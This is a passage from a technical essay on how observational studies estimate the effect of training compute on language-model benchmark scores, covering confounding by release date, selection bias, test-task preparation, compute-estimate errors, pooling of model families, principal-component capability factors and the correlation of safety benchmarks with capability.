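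*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) makes a broader comparison, covering over 1,400 checkpoints, including some from Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen also trained 18 models themselves, with 73 checkpoints each, for a total of 1,314. They used six random seeds for each of three architectures: the transformer, which most current language models use, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. Even these 18 runs are not fully independent, because models with the same seed but different architectures were trained on the same text in the same order.

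Michaelov and colleagues found that models went through the same phases in the same order across seeds, architectures, datasets and sizes. Models first predict words largely according to how common they are. Later their predictions depend more on which words usually follow the preceding few, and they take longer phrases into account as training continues. The timing of the phases varied. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, while in another family the larger model went through them later.

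They also compared the probabilities that their 18 models assigned to the same words. From step 80 onwards, the correlation was at least 0.93, both between seeds and between architectures. Each comparison uses models at the same step, and the correlation is calculated across words instead of checkpoints, so elapsed training can't inflate this figure. However, word frequency can still inflate it, since every model learns early on that common words are likely. This is good evidence that these models learn in a similar way, though the Mamba and RWKV models were small, with 130 and 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

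Analysts can use block resampling to get a margin of error that accounts for autocorrelation. Ordinary resampling, which *Chinchilla Scaling* used to estimate the uncertainty of its constants, repeatedly draws single observations at random. If the observations are neighbouring checkpoints, this breaks up their order and usually makes the margin too narrow. Block resampling draws whole stretches of consecutive checkpoints, which preserves the autocorrelation within each stretch. It needs many stretches, each long enough to be nearly independent of the others. A run with 100 checkpoints and an autocorrelation of 0.95 can't meet both conditions, because a deviation takes about 58 checkpoints to fade to a twentieth of its size. With repeated runs, the natural block is the entire run. Liu and colleagues resampled their errors this way, but they had three runs, which allow only ten different combinations,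 and they call the resulting intervals purely descriptive.

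## Public models, release dates and better algorithms

Scores of models from different developers don't depend on one another as those of neighbouring checkpoints do, but release date is the main confounder in observational samples. Newer models tend to use more training compute, and they also have better data, architectures and training methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses "algorithmic progress" to cover all improvements other than added compute that let a model reach the same capability with less compute.

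Epoch AI compared public models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they mishandled the answer format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, they rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

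On both tests, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V2, released 11 months later, scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute. On MATH Level 5, Mistral Large scored 21% in February 2024 with an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 58% seven months later with 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The slopes of 12 and 17 points therefore partly reflect better training methods.

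### How release date inflates the slope

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points to a score, and each year of better recipes adds another 6:

score = constant + 8x + 6t

where x is log compute and t is the release date in years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grew 4.17-fold a year, or 0.62 orders of magnitude. If every model in the sample follows that trend exactly, compute takes 1/0.62, or 1.61, years to grow tenfold. Over that time, better recipes add 9.7 points and compute adds 8. An analyst who plots score against compute alone finds a slope of 17.7, more than twice the true effect of compute. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

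More generally, the slope is 8 + 6d, where d is how many years later models are released, on average, for each tenfold increase in compute. A sample that includes small and large models from every year has a lower d. For example, if release dates are spread evenly over three years and log compute has a standard deviation of 1 at any date, d is 0.36 and the slope is 10.2. The bias is largest in charts that show only each year's largest models.

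In this example, a developer who increases training compute tenfold without changing the recipe will gain 8 points, not the 17.7 that the line predicts. The line still correctly forecasts progress of 11 points a year as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. If compute growth halves and recipes keep improving, scores will rise by 8.5 points a year, but the line will predict only 5.5.

### Why adding the date may not help

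Adding release date to the regression can separate the effect of compute from that of release date only if models of the same age differ in compute. If the logarithm of compute is perfectly correlated with release date, there are no such differences, and a slope of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute plus 6 points per year fits the data as well as 17.7 points per tenfold increase and 0 per year, or 0 per tenfold increase and 11 per year.

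Real samples are less extreme, but the problem remains when date almost determines compute. For example, 30 models released over three years might have a correlation of 0.95 between date and log compute, and scores that scatter around the true relation by 5 points. A typical 95% interval for the compute slope would then run from about −3 to 19, which includes both no effect and the uncorrected 17.7. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take nearly 800 models. Fewer than 30 would be enough if log compute had a standard deviation of 1 at any given date, so variation in compute among models of the same age matters more than the number of models.

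Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) ran into this difficulty in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and multiplied model size and data by factors that grow exponentially with the release year, so that each parameter and token counts for more in a newer model. Their preferred version predicted the loss of held-out models with an R² of about 0.91.

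Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly saving of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. They acknowledge that algorithms and scale improved together in their data, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. The R² of 0.91 shows that compute and date together predict loss well, but not how much each contributed.

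### The decomposition of 809 models

A larger sample with more variation in compute should do better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected them for guessing and fitted

ln[y/(1 − y)] = constant + bx + period + developer + model

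where y is the score as a fraction and x is log compute. The period term is the same for all models released in one of three periods, and represents progress shared across the field. The developer term captures a lasting advantage of one company, the "secret sauce" of the title. The model term is whatever remains.

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The estimate of b is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a model's chance of a right answer from 30% to 49%, or from 80% to 90%. Shared progress between the first and last periods added 0.69 to the log-odds, the same as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

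Mertens and colleagues then divided the variance in scores among the explanatory factors. Because these factors overlap, they used the Shapley method, which adds the factors in every order and averages how much each one raises R². Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variance, model-specific factors for 47%, and shared progress and developer advantage together for the remaining 21%. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the model-specific share falls to 36%. Across the samples they tried, shared progress accounts for 3–10% and developer advantage for 14–34%.

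Shared progress can have a low share even if recipes improved substantially, because a factor's share of variance depends on how widely it ranges within the sample. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, while shared progress amounted to only a factor of 7.5. Adding more very small models would raise compute's share even if the effect of compute stayed the same. The shares also depend on the Shapley method's convention for dividing overlap. If date and compute explained exactly the same half of the variance, the method would assign a quarter to each.

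Compute looks more important at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late model. These shares depend on the baseline, so the change between two models is easier to interpret. The table splits this change in log-odds. The last column comes from a rerun that excludes 16 proprietary models whose compute figures came from an outside website. In that rerun, DeepSeek V3 is the best late model.

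| Factor | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer advantage | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 | −0.7 |

The total gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 was 2.5, which is less than compute alone would predict. However, this calculation applies one slope to models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. With the lower slope, the 5,000-fold increase in compute between the two models would account for a gain of about 1.7, or roughly 70% of the total. Compute would still be the largest factor, but better recipes could explain much more of the gain than the single slope suggests.

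The estimate of shared progress is no more stable. Splitting the models the same way gives a 1.7-fold saving in compute among the smaller models and a 51-fold saving among the larger ones. Each half has only 61 models, so both figures are rough. The full sample also has fewer independent observations than its size suggests, because 770 models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data derive from only 211 base models.

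The formula also assumes that a better recipe multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Such a gain can't be divided cleanly between algorithms and compute, because most of it appears only at large scale. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time. It was 0.64 in the first period and 0.80 in the last, but the standard error on the difference was 0.19, so the data neither establish such an effect nor rule it out.

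### When better recipes go with more compute, or less

A regression that includes release date still assumes that developers with better algorithms in a given year don't systematically use more or less compute than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption is unlikely to hold, because companies choose their compute budgets after seeing how good their algorithms are.

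In the earlier example, each year of better recipes is equivalent to 6/8 of an order of magnitude more compute, a 5.6-fold saving. Now suppose that, among models of the same age, those with ten times more compute also have recipes that add 3 points. The regression attributes those points to compute, so the estimated compute slope rises from 8 to 11. Because the data fix the total improvement per year, the estimated yearly gain falls from 6 to 4.1, and the estimated saving from algorithmic progress falls to 2.4-fold per year. If models with ten times more compute have recipes that are 3 points worse, the estimated slope is 5, the yearly gain is 7.9, and the saving is 37-fold per year.

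Whitfill proves the general result for the formula of Ho and colleagues, simplified to depend only on data and date. The method understates algorithmic progress if better algorithms go with larger datasets in the same year, and overstates it if they go with smaller datasets, provided the negative correlation is not too strong. Whitfill ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and release years, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and dataset size gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. The size of the bias depends on how much Whitfill assumed algorithms vary between developers.

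The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with a huge dataset probably also has good engineers, but one with better algorithms may not need as much data to stay ahead. A comment on the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a possible example of a negative correlation. The commenter says that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drive the post's high estimate of progress, and that many people believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms.

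Whitfill also makes a rough estimate by comparing published exponents on data. The exponent is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, whereas Ho and colleagues found about 0.04, so they might have overstated progress ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and it deserves little weight because the experiments fitted a formula with a floor, E, which Ho and colleagues mostly left out. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the data term contributes only 0.142 to Chinchilla's loss of 1.92, so a formula without a floor would have an exponent of about 0.02 at that scale, even without selection.

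More public models would not remove selection bias. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an instrument. An instrument changes how much compute a developer uses without affecting the quality of its algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might serve as an instrument if the developer did not use the delay to improve its algorithms.

### Training on the test task

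Some of the apparent progress at equal compute comes from preparing models for the tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". Developers do it by, for example, adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers distinguish it from cheating, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data.

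They evaluated 56 base models, which are models without instruction tuning, with up to 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

accuracy = chance + a·max(0, x − x₀) + θ·new

where x is log compute, x₀ is the point below which models only guess, and "new" is 1 for models trained after the cut-off and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

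Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose adjusting the comparison by giving every model the same preparation before testing it. They fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ fell to 0.5 points on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The fit with compute also improved, and R² rose from 0.943 to 0.989 on MMLU and from 0.901 to 0.958 on GSM8K.

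To check the explanation, they fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The gaps were 9 and 22 points, similar to those between old and new models. Further fine-tuning of both groups closed the gaps again.

They also varied the format of the questions. On ARC-Challenge and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no advantage when the score depended on which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation. When the same questions were multiple choice, with the options listed, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to the most probable continuation shrank their lead from 7 points to about 1. The newer models' lead came mostly from being better at multiple choice rather than from greater knowledge. Memorised test questions would be a poor explanation, since changing the format alone creates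 or removes the gap.

Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing at any size. After it, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the best scores at each level of compute improved after November 2023, but the adjustment reduced that improvement to about a sixth of its original size.

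Test preparation may explain an odd result in the decomposition of 809 models. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress jumps by 0.70 from the first period to the second, which begins in October 2023, and then stays flat at 0.69. A one-time spread of test preparation in late 2023 would produce this pattern, whereas steady improvement in algorithms would have raised the estimate again in the third period. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that test preparation also affects MMLU-Pro, the test used in the decomposition. The match in timing is only suggestive, since the mix of models also changed between periods.

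The adjustment can hide real differences between models. A base model that can already solve school mathematics problems is more useful to someone who won't fine-tune it than one that first needs training on 600,000 examples. The adjusted score measures what a model can do after equal preparation, so it is better suited to studying what pretraining compute contributes than to comparing models as people use them.

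### Errors in the compute figures

For most closed models, the compute figure is an outsider's estimate. Epoch AI based its figure for Mistral Large on a news report that training cost less than €20 million, and assumed that each chip-hour cost €1.90 and that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. For GLM-4 it used the developer's token count and an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters. It left many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, out of its trends because it had no estimate for them.

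On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and an author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) states that the figure includes post-training. In a reply there, a commenter who had estimated the pretraining of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP revised their assumptions to fit a figure about a quarter of that. The commenter also noted that, because McCandlish said only "most", the largest Claude models could still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

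The effect of errors in compute estimates on the slope depends on which models they affect. If every estimate is twice the true value, the line shifts sideways and the slope stays the same. Overestimating compute for only the largest models makes the slope too shallow, and underestimating it makes the slope too steep. Suppose four models trained with 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP score 40, 50, 60 and 70%, a slope of 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. If an analyst overestimates the last model's compute by a factor of four, the slope falls to 8.3. The correlation is still 0.99, so a high correlation doesn't rule out this kind of error.

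Random errors in the compute estimates also make the slope shallower, and adding release date to the regression makes it shallower still. In the example with true effects of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute and 6 points per year, suppose log compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 at any given date and estimates of it have an error of 0.29, like Epoch AI's confident estimates. The compute slope falls to about 6.0 and the yearly gain rises to about 7.2. Algorithmic progress then appears to cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 16 each year instead of 5.6, because the release-date coefficient includes some of the gains from compute.

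Overestimating a model's compute makes the model look inefficient in a decomposition. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about 40 times the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. Their coefficients imply that GPT-4.5 scored about 0.5 lower in log-odds than expected for an OpenAI model of that date and compute. GPT-4.5 may have been inefficient, but a compute estimate about four times too high would produce the same shortfall.

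Their rerun without outside estimates uses 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP for DeepSeek V3, which matches 6ND with all 671 billion parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same slope, compute's contribution to the gain over Llama 2 70B would then fall from 1.5 to about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. The finding that compute dominates at the frontier therefore depends heavily on how one counts the compute of a few models.

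Even exact figures for each training run would omit some of the compute used to develop a model. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so quickly that a run's total compute reflects capability much less well than pretraining loss does. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments and synthetic data. A regression on the compute of final training runs attributes the results of those experiments to better algorithms, although compute helped produce them.

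## Pooling model families and common capability factors

An observational sample usually mixes several model families. Even if every model had the same release date, a single line fitted to all of them could have a slope that differs from the slope within every family.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Family A score (%) | Family B score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | – | 50 |
| 10²² | 30 | 60 |
| 10²³ | 40 | 70 |
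| 10²⁴ | 50 | – |

Within each family, scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a correlation of 1. A line fitted to all six data points rises only 1.8 points per tenfold increase, and the pooled correlation is 0.13. An analyst who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that compute has little effect on capability.

The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within families and the slope between family averages. Family A averages 40% at 10²³ FLOP and family B averages 60% at 10²², so the line between the averages falls by 20 points per tenfold increase. Of the variation in log compute, 4 parts in 5.5 lie within families and 1.5 between them:

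(4 × 10 + 1.5 × (−20)) / 5.5 = 1.8

Pooling can also make the slope too steep. Suppose family B kept its recipe but used 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and scored 70, 80 and 90%. The family with the better recipe now also uses more compute, so the pooled slope is 18.2, with a correlation of 0.81. This chart looks far more convincing than the previous one, but its slope is just as far from the within-family slope of 10.

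### Separate levels for each family

The simplest repair gives each family its own intercept and keeps one slope for all of them:

score = a_f + bx

Here x is log compute and a_f sets the level of family f. Fitting this formula is the same as subtracting each family's average log compute and average score before drawing the line. It gives b = 10 in both versions of the example. The intercepts differ by 30 points, so family B scores as high as family A would with a thousand times more compute.

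A family with only one model provides no information about b, because its single point becomes zero after the subtraction. Such families are common. For *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset from public leaderboards that has 285 models in 170 families.

A hierarchical model makes better use of small families. It treats the intercepts as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. If the intercepts have a standard deviation of τ and models scatter around their family's line with a standard deviation of σ, the weight on a family's own data is

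nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

where n is the number of models in the family. With τ = 10 points and σ = 5, a lone model that scores 10 points above the common line gets a family effect of 8 points, and the other 2 count as chance. For four models that average 10 points above the line, the family effect is 9.4.

The hierarchical model also uses some of the difference between families to estimate the slope. With the same τ and σ, it gives slopes of 9.2 and 10.8 in the two versions of the example. The remaining bias comes from assuming that a family's level is unrelated to its compute, which is similar to the assumption Whitfill criticised in estimates of algorithmic progress. Adding each family's average compute as another variable removes this bias. Analysts can also let the slope vary between families, which makes sense if some recipes gain more from compute than others.

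### Relatives in the sample

Family labels are often incomplete because many public models are fine-tuned or merged versions of others, and their developers don't always say which. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) inferred lineages from the models' outputs with a method from population genetics, treating prompts as genes and the models' continuations as variants of those genes.

Yax and colleagues cut off 128 passages of mathematical text partway through, had each model continue each passage 32 times, and compared the first four characters. The similarity between two models is

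S = Σ P₁(a|g) · P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²]

where P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of prompt g that begin with a, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. S is 1 if the two models give the same continuations equally often and 0 if they never give the same one. From these similarities, the researchers built family trees. For five descendants of the model Mistral 7B with known ancestry, the tree matched the true one. Among 111 open and 45 closed models, the method recovered most known families.

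Yax and colleagues then used the similarities to predict the open models' benchmark scores, leaving out one family at a time. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.68 on average and explained 48.2% of the variance. Within families, the average correlation was 0.64, and they put the explained variance at 52.2%, although the square of 0.64 is only 41%. Some of the within-family correlations were negative, and squaring them counts failed predictions as explained variance.

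Models with similar outputs tend to have similar scores, although common ancestry is only one possible reason. Predictions for a family that was left out had to rely on its similarities to other families, which could come from shared training data or from being about equally good at continuing mathematical text.

For groups of m related models, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

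where ρ is the correlation between relatives' distances from the fitted line. This applies to compute slopes because a fine-tuned copy usually has nearly the same training compute as its base model. In the decomposition of 809 models, 770 came from only 211 base models, about 3.6 per base. If ρ were 0.8 and the groups were equal in size, those 770 models would be worth about 250 independent ones. An analyst can keep one model per base, or resample whole groups to get an honest margin of error.

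### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues pooled many model families by comparing them on capability measures that have the same meaning in every family, rather than on a single compute axis.

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the eight scores to a few components. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. All eight benchmarks have positive weights in the first component, from 0.55 for GSM8K to 0.08 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so they interpret it as general capability.

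The next step connects the components to compute within each family:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

Each model family f has a fitted line S = θ_f log₁₀(C) + ν_f, where S is a model's value on a component, C is its training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are the family's slope and intercept. For the first component, the slope per tenfold increase in compute is 0.52 in Llama-2, 0.43 in Qwen1.5, 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in OPT. These lines convert a model's compute into the equivalent compute for a reference family. For example, the Qwen1.5 line gives a value of 0.34 at 10²³ FLOP, which the Llama-2 line reaches at about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

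Ruan and colleagues treat θ_f as a family's efficiency at turning compute into capability, but part of the fourfold difference between Llama-2 and OPT may come from the benchmark scores themselves. GSM8K has the largest weight, and weak models score near zero on it whatever their family. Many of the OPT and Pythia models used far less compute than any Llama-2 model, so they are on a flatter part of the curve.

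The last step uses an S-curve in the first three components to predict performance on a new task. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. They lowered the compute limit for arithmetic tasks, because the original limit would have included many models with near-perfect scores, and dropped GSM8K from the components. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from their mean squared errors.

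| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Some of the 30 test models were larger siblings of models in the fit, such as the two bigger Llama-2 models, so the test was not independent of those model families. But Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and found four months later that they accurately predicted how 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, performed on these tasks. They also used only weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would perform as agents on the AgentBench benchmark, with a typical error of about 1.5 points.

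The agent forecast predicted scores from other scores, so it didn't need compute figures, which were not public for those two models. But a developer planning a larger model would first have to forecast the inputs, as with the likelihood law of Schaeffer and colleagues. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't carry over directly to pretraining decisions.

Cai and colleagues object that separate coefficients for every family are hard to interpret and predict poorly. In their model, families differ in level but share the effects of size and data:

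ability = family effect + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N · log D)

Each model has four such abilities. Cai and colleagues tie them to mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning by assigning one benchmark to each. They convert abilities into scores with an S-curve whose floor is the score expected from guessing. The family effects are random, as in the hierarchical model above, so the researchers can give a prediction interval for an untested model instead of a single number.

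Sharing the coefficients is reasonable if Ruan and colleagues' slopes differ mainly because of floors, which the S-curve accounts for, but less so if training recipes differ in how much they gain from scale. The data provide little evidence about which is true, because 285 models in 170 families leave only 115 independent comparisons within families. Cai and colleagues also count Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version as independent families, although the second derives from the first, so their intervals may be too narrow.

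### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal components require a nearly complete table of scores, but old and new models rarely take the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the full table. It fits each benchmark with the same S-curve that Truong and colleagues used for single questions, so each benchmark has one difficulty and one sharpness. The method can place an easy test and a hard one on a common scale when some models have taken both.

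Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0. They also set its sharpness to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to a WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which corresponds to 93%. The published index rescales these values to the familiar range around 150.

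The index formula doesn't use compute or release date, so a correlation between the index and compute is not built in. The index depends on which benchmarks it includes, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. A single number also hides differences between skills. For example, Claude models do better than their index scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

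The effect of compute on capability was again estimated within model families. Capability rose by 0.41 per tenfold increase in compute among Llama models, 0.46 among Llama 2 models and 0.28 among Llama 3.1 models. The remaining progress at the frontier was then attributed to better algorithms, which avoids having to separate compute from release date in one regression. But the result depends heavily on the chosen family. The compute needed for a given capability falls about 4-fold a year with the Llama 2 slope and about 20-fold with the Llama 3.1 slope.

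### Does the general factor stand in for size?

A first component that explains most of the variance may sound like a discovery about the nature of AI, but it follows from the fact that benchmarks correlate with one another. If every pair among p standardised benchmarks has the correlation r, the first component explains a share of

[1 + (p − 1)r] / p

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used 12 capability benchmarks whose average correlation among chat models was 0.675. If every pair of benchmarks had that correlation, the first principal component would explain 70% of the variance in scores, close to the 70.8% it actually explained. Anything that raises all the scores together can produce such a component, whether it is model size, compute or better training methods.

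*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that model size is the main reason. This master's thesis analyses 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. It uses factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but allows for measurement error in each task. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Its relation to log parameter count had an R² of 0.474, although the factor analysis did not use parameter counts.

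Kearns concludes that a general factor of this kind is best explained as a proxy for scale, but the thesis's results support a weaker claim. An R² of 0.474 leaves more than half of the factor's variation unexplained. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the total variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Differences in compute may still explain some of what remains, since models of the same size can differ greatly in training tokens.

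Kearns's alternative adds model size to the factor analysis and converts scores to log-odds. The dominant factor then disappears, and the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The conversion to log-odds accounts for nearly all of this change, since the same log-odds analysis without size gives 41%, 37% and 14%. The original analysis therefore seems to have found a single dominant factor more because of the scale used for the scores than because it left out size.

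Kearns also tested which method best predicts the performance of the strongest fifth of models on a task left out of the analysis. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for principal components like those of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task. The much larger error for size alone is further evidence that the components contain information besides size.

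### The reliability of a slope

The choice between raw scores and a general factor also affects how far a slope holds from one setting to another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied this with more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They regressed raw scores on the logarithm of parameter count and let both the level and the slope vary by benchmark, architecture, contributor and type of post-training. They define the reliability of the average slope b as

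R = b² / (b² + variance of the slope across settings)

Reliability in this sense is 1 if the slope is the same in every setting and 0.5 if the slope's standard deviation across settings equals its average. It does not measure how well the points fit a line or whether size causes the gain.

For raw scores, the reliability was 0.53. At that reliability, if the average slope were 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the slopes would have a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. If they were normally distributed, about one in seven would be negative. An analyst who applied the average slope to a new benchmark or group of models could easily be far off.

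Hardy and colleagues then estimated abilities from the answers to individual questions. Each answer depends on a general ability shared by all six benchmarks and on one specific to its benchmark. After they controlled for contributor and post-training, the slope of general ability on log parameter count had a reliability of 0.97. With an average slope of 10, this would mean a standard deviation of only 1.8.

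Hardy and colleagues warn that 0.53 and 0.97 are not directly interchangeable. The raw-score figure of 0.53 includes differences between benchmarks, which a single general ability can't have. They attribute about 53% of the slope's variance to components that involve the benchmark, and leaving those out would raise the raw-score reliability to about 0.70. The variation behind the 0.97 also comes from repeated fits to different samples of questions, so that figure is better evidence that the slope would hold for different questions than for different developers.

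The general factor still explains why raw slopes vary so much. General ability rose by 1.05 units per tenfold increase in parameters. Of the six benchmark-specific abilities, only the one for MMLU-Pro rose substantially, by 0.52, while the changes in the other five ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. A benchmark score therefore rises with size mostly to the extent that it depends on general ability. IFEval, which tests instruction following, also depends heavily on post-training, so its slope will be weak or erratic across models with different post-training.

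These are slopes on parameter count, and the same reliability need not hold for compute.

### Judging a benchmark by its correlation

Ren and colleagues used compute and capability to study what a benchmark measures, rather than using a benchmark to study how compute affects capability. They examined benchmarks that researchers present as measures of AI safety. If larger models score higher on such a benchmark without any work on safety, a developer can pass off an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

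The study scored each of 26 chat models on capability using the first component of 12 capability benchmarks. It then calculated the Spearman correlation between these capability scores and the models' safety scores, which were reversed where necessary so that higher always meant safer. It repeated the calculation with training compute in place of capability scores for the 21 models with compute estimates. It compared the results with the average correlation between capability benchmarks, 0.675, and counted anything below 0.40 as low.

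| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
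| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. The two columns mostly agree, but this is weak confirmation because capability and compute correlated at 0.965 among base models. The lower correlations are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level, and several of these models are related, so they are not independent.

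The study's clearest example uses two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On MMLU, the Brier score, with its sign reversed, correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while another measure, the root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 0.201. The formulas explain the difference:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

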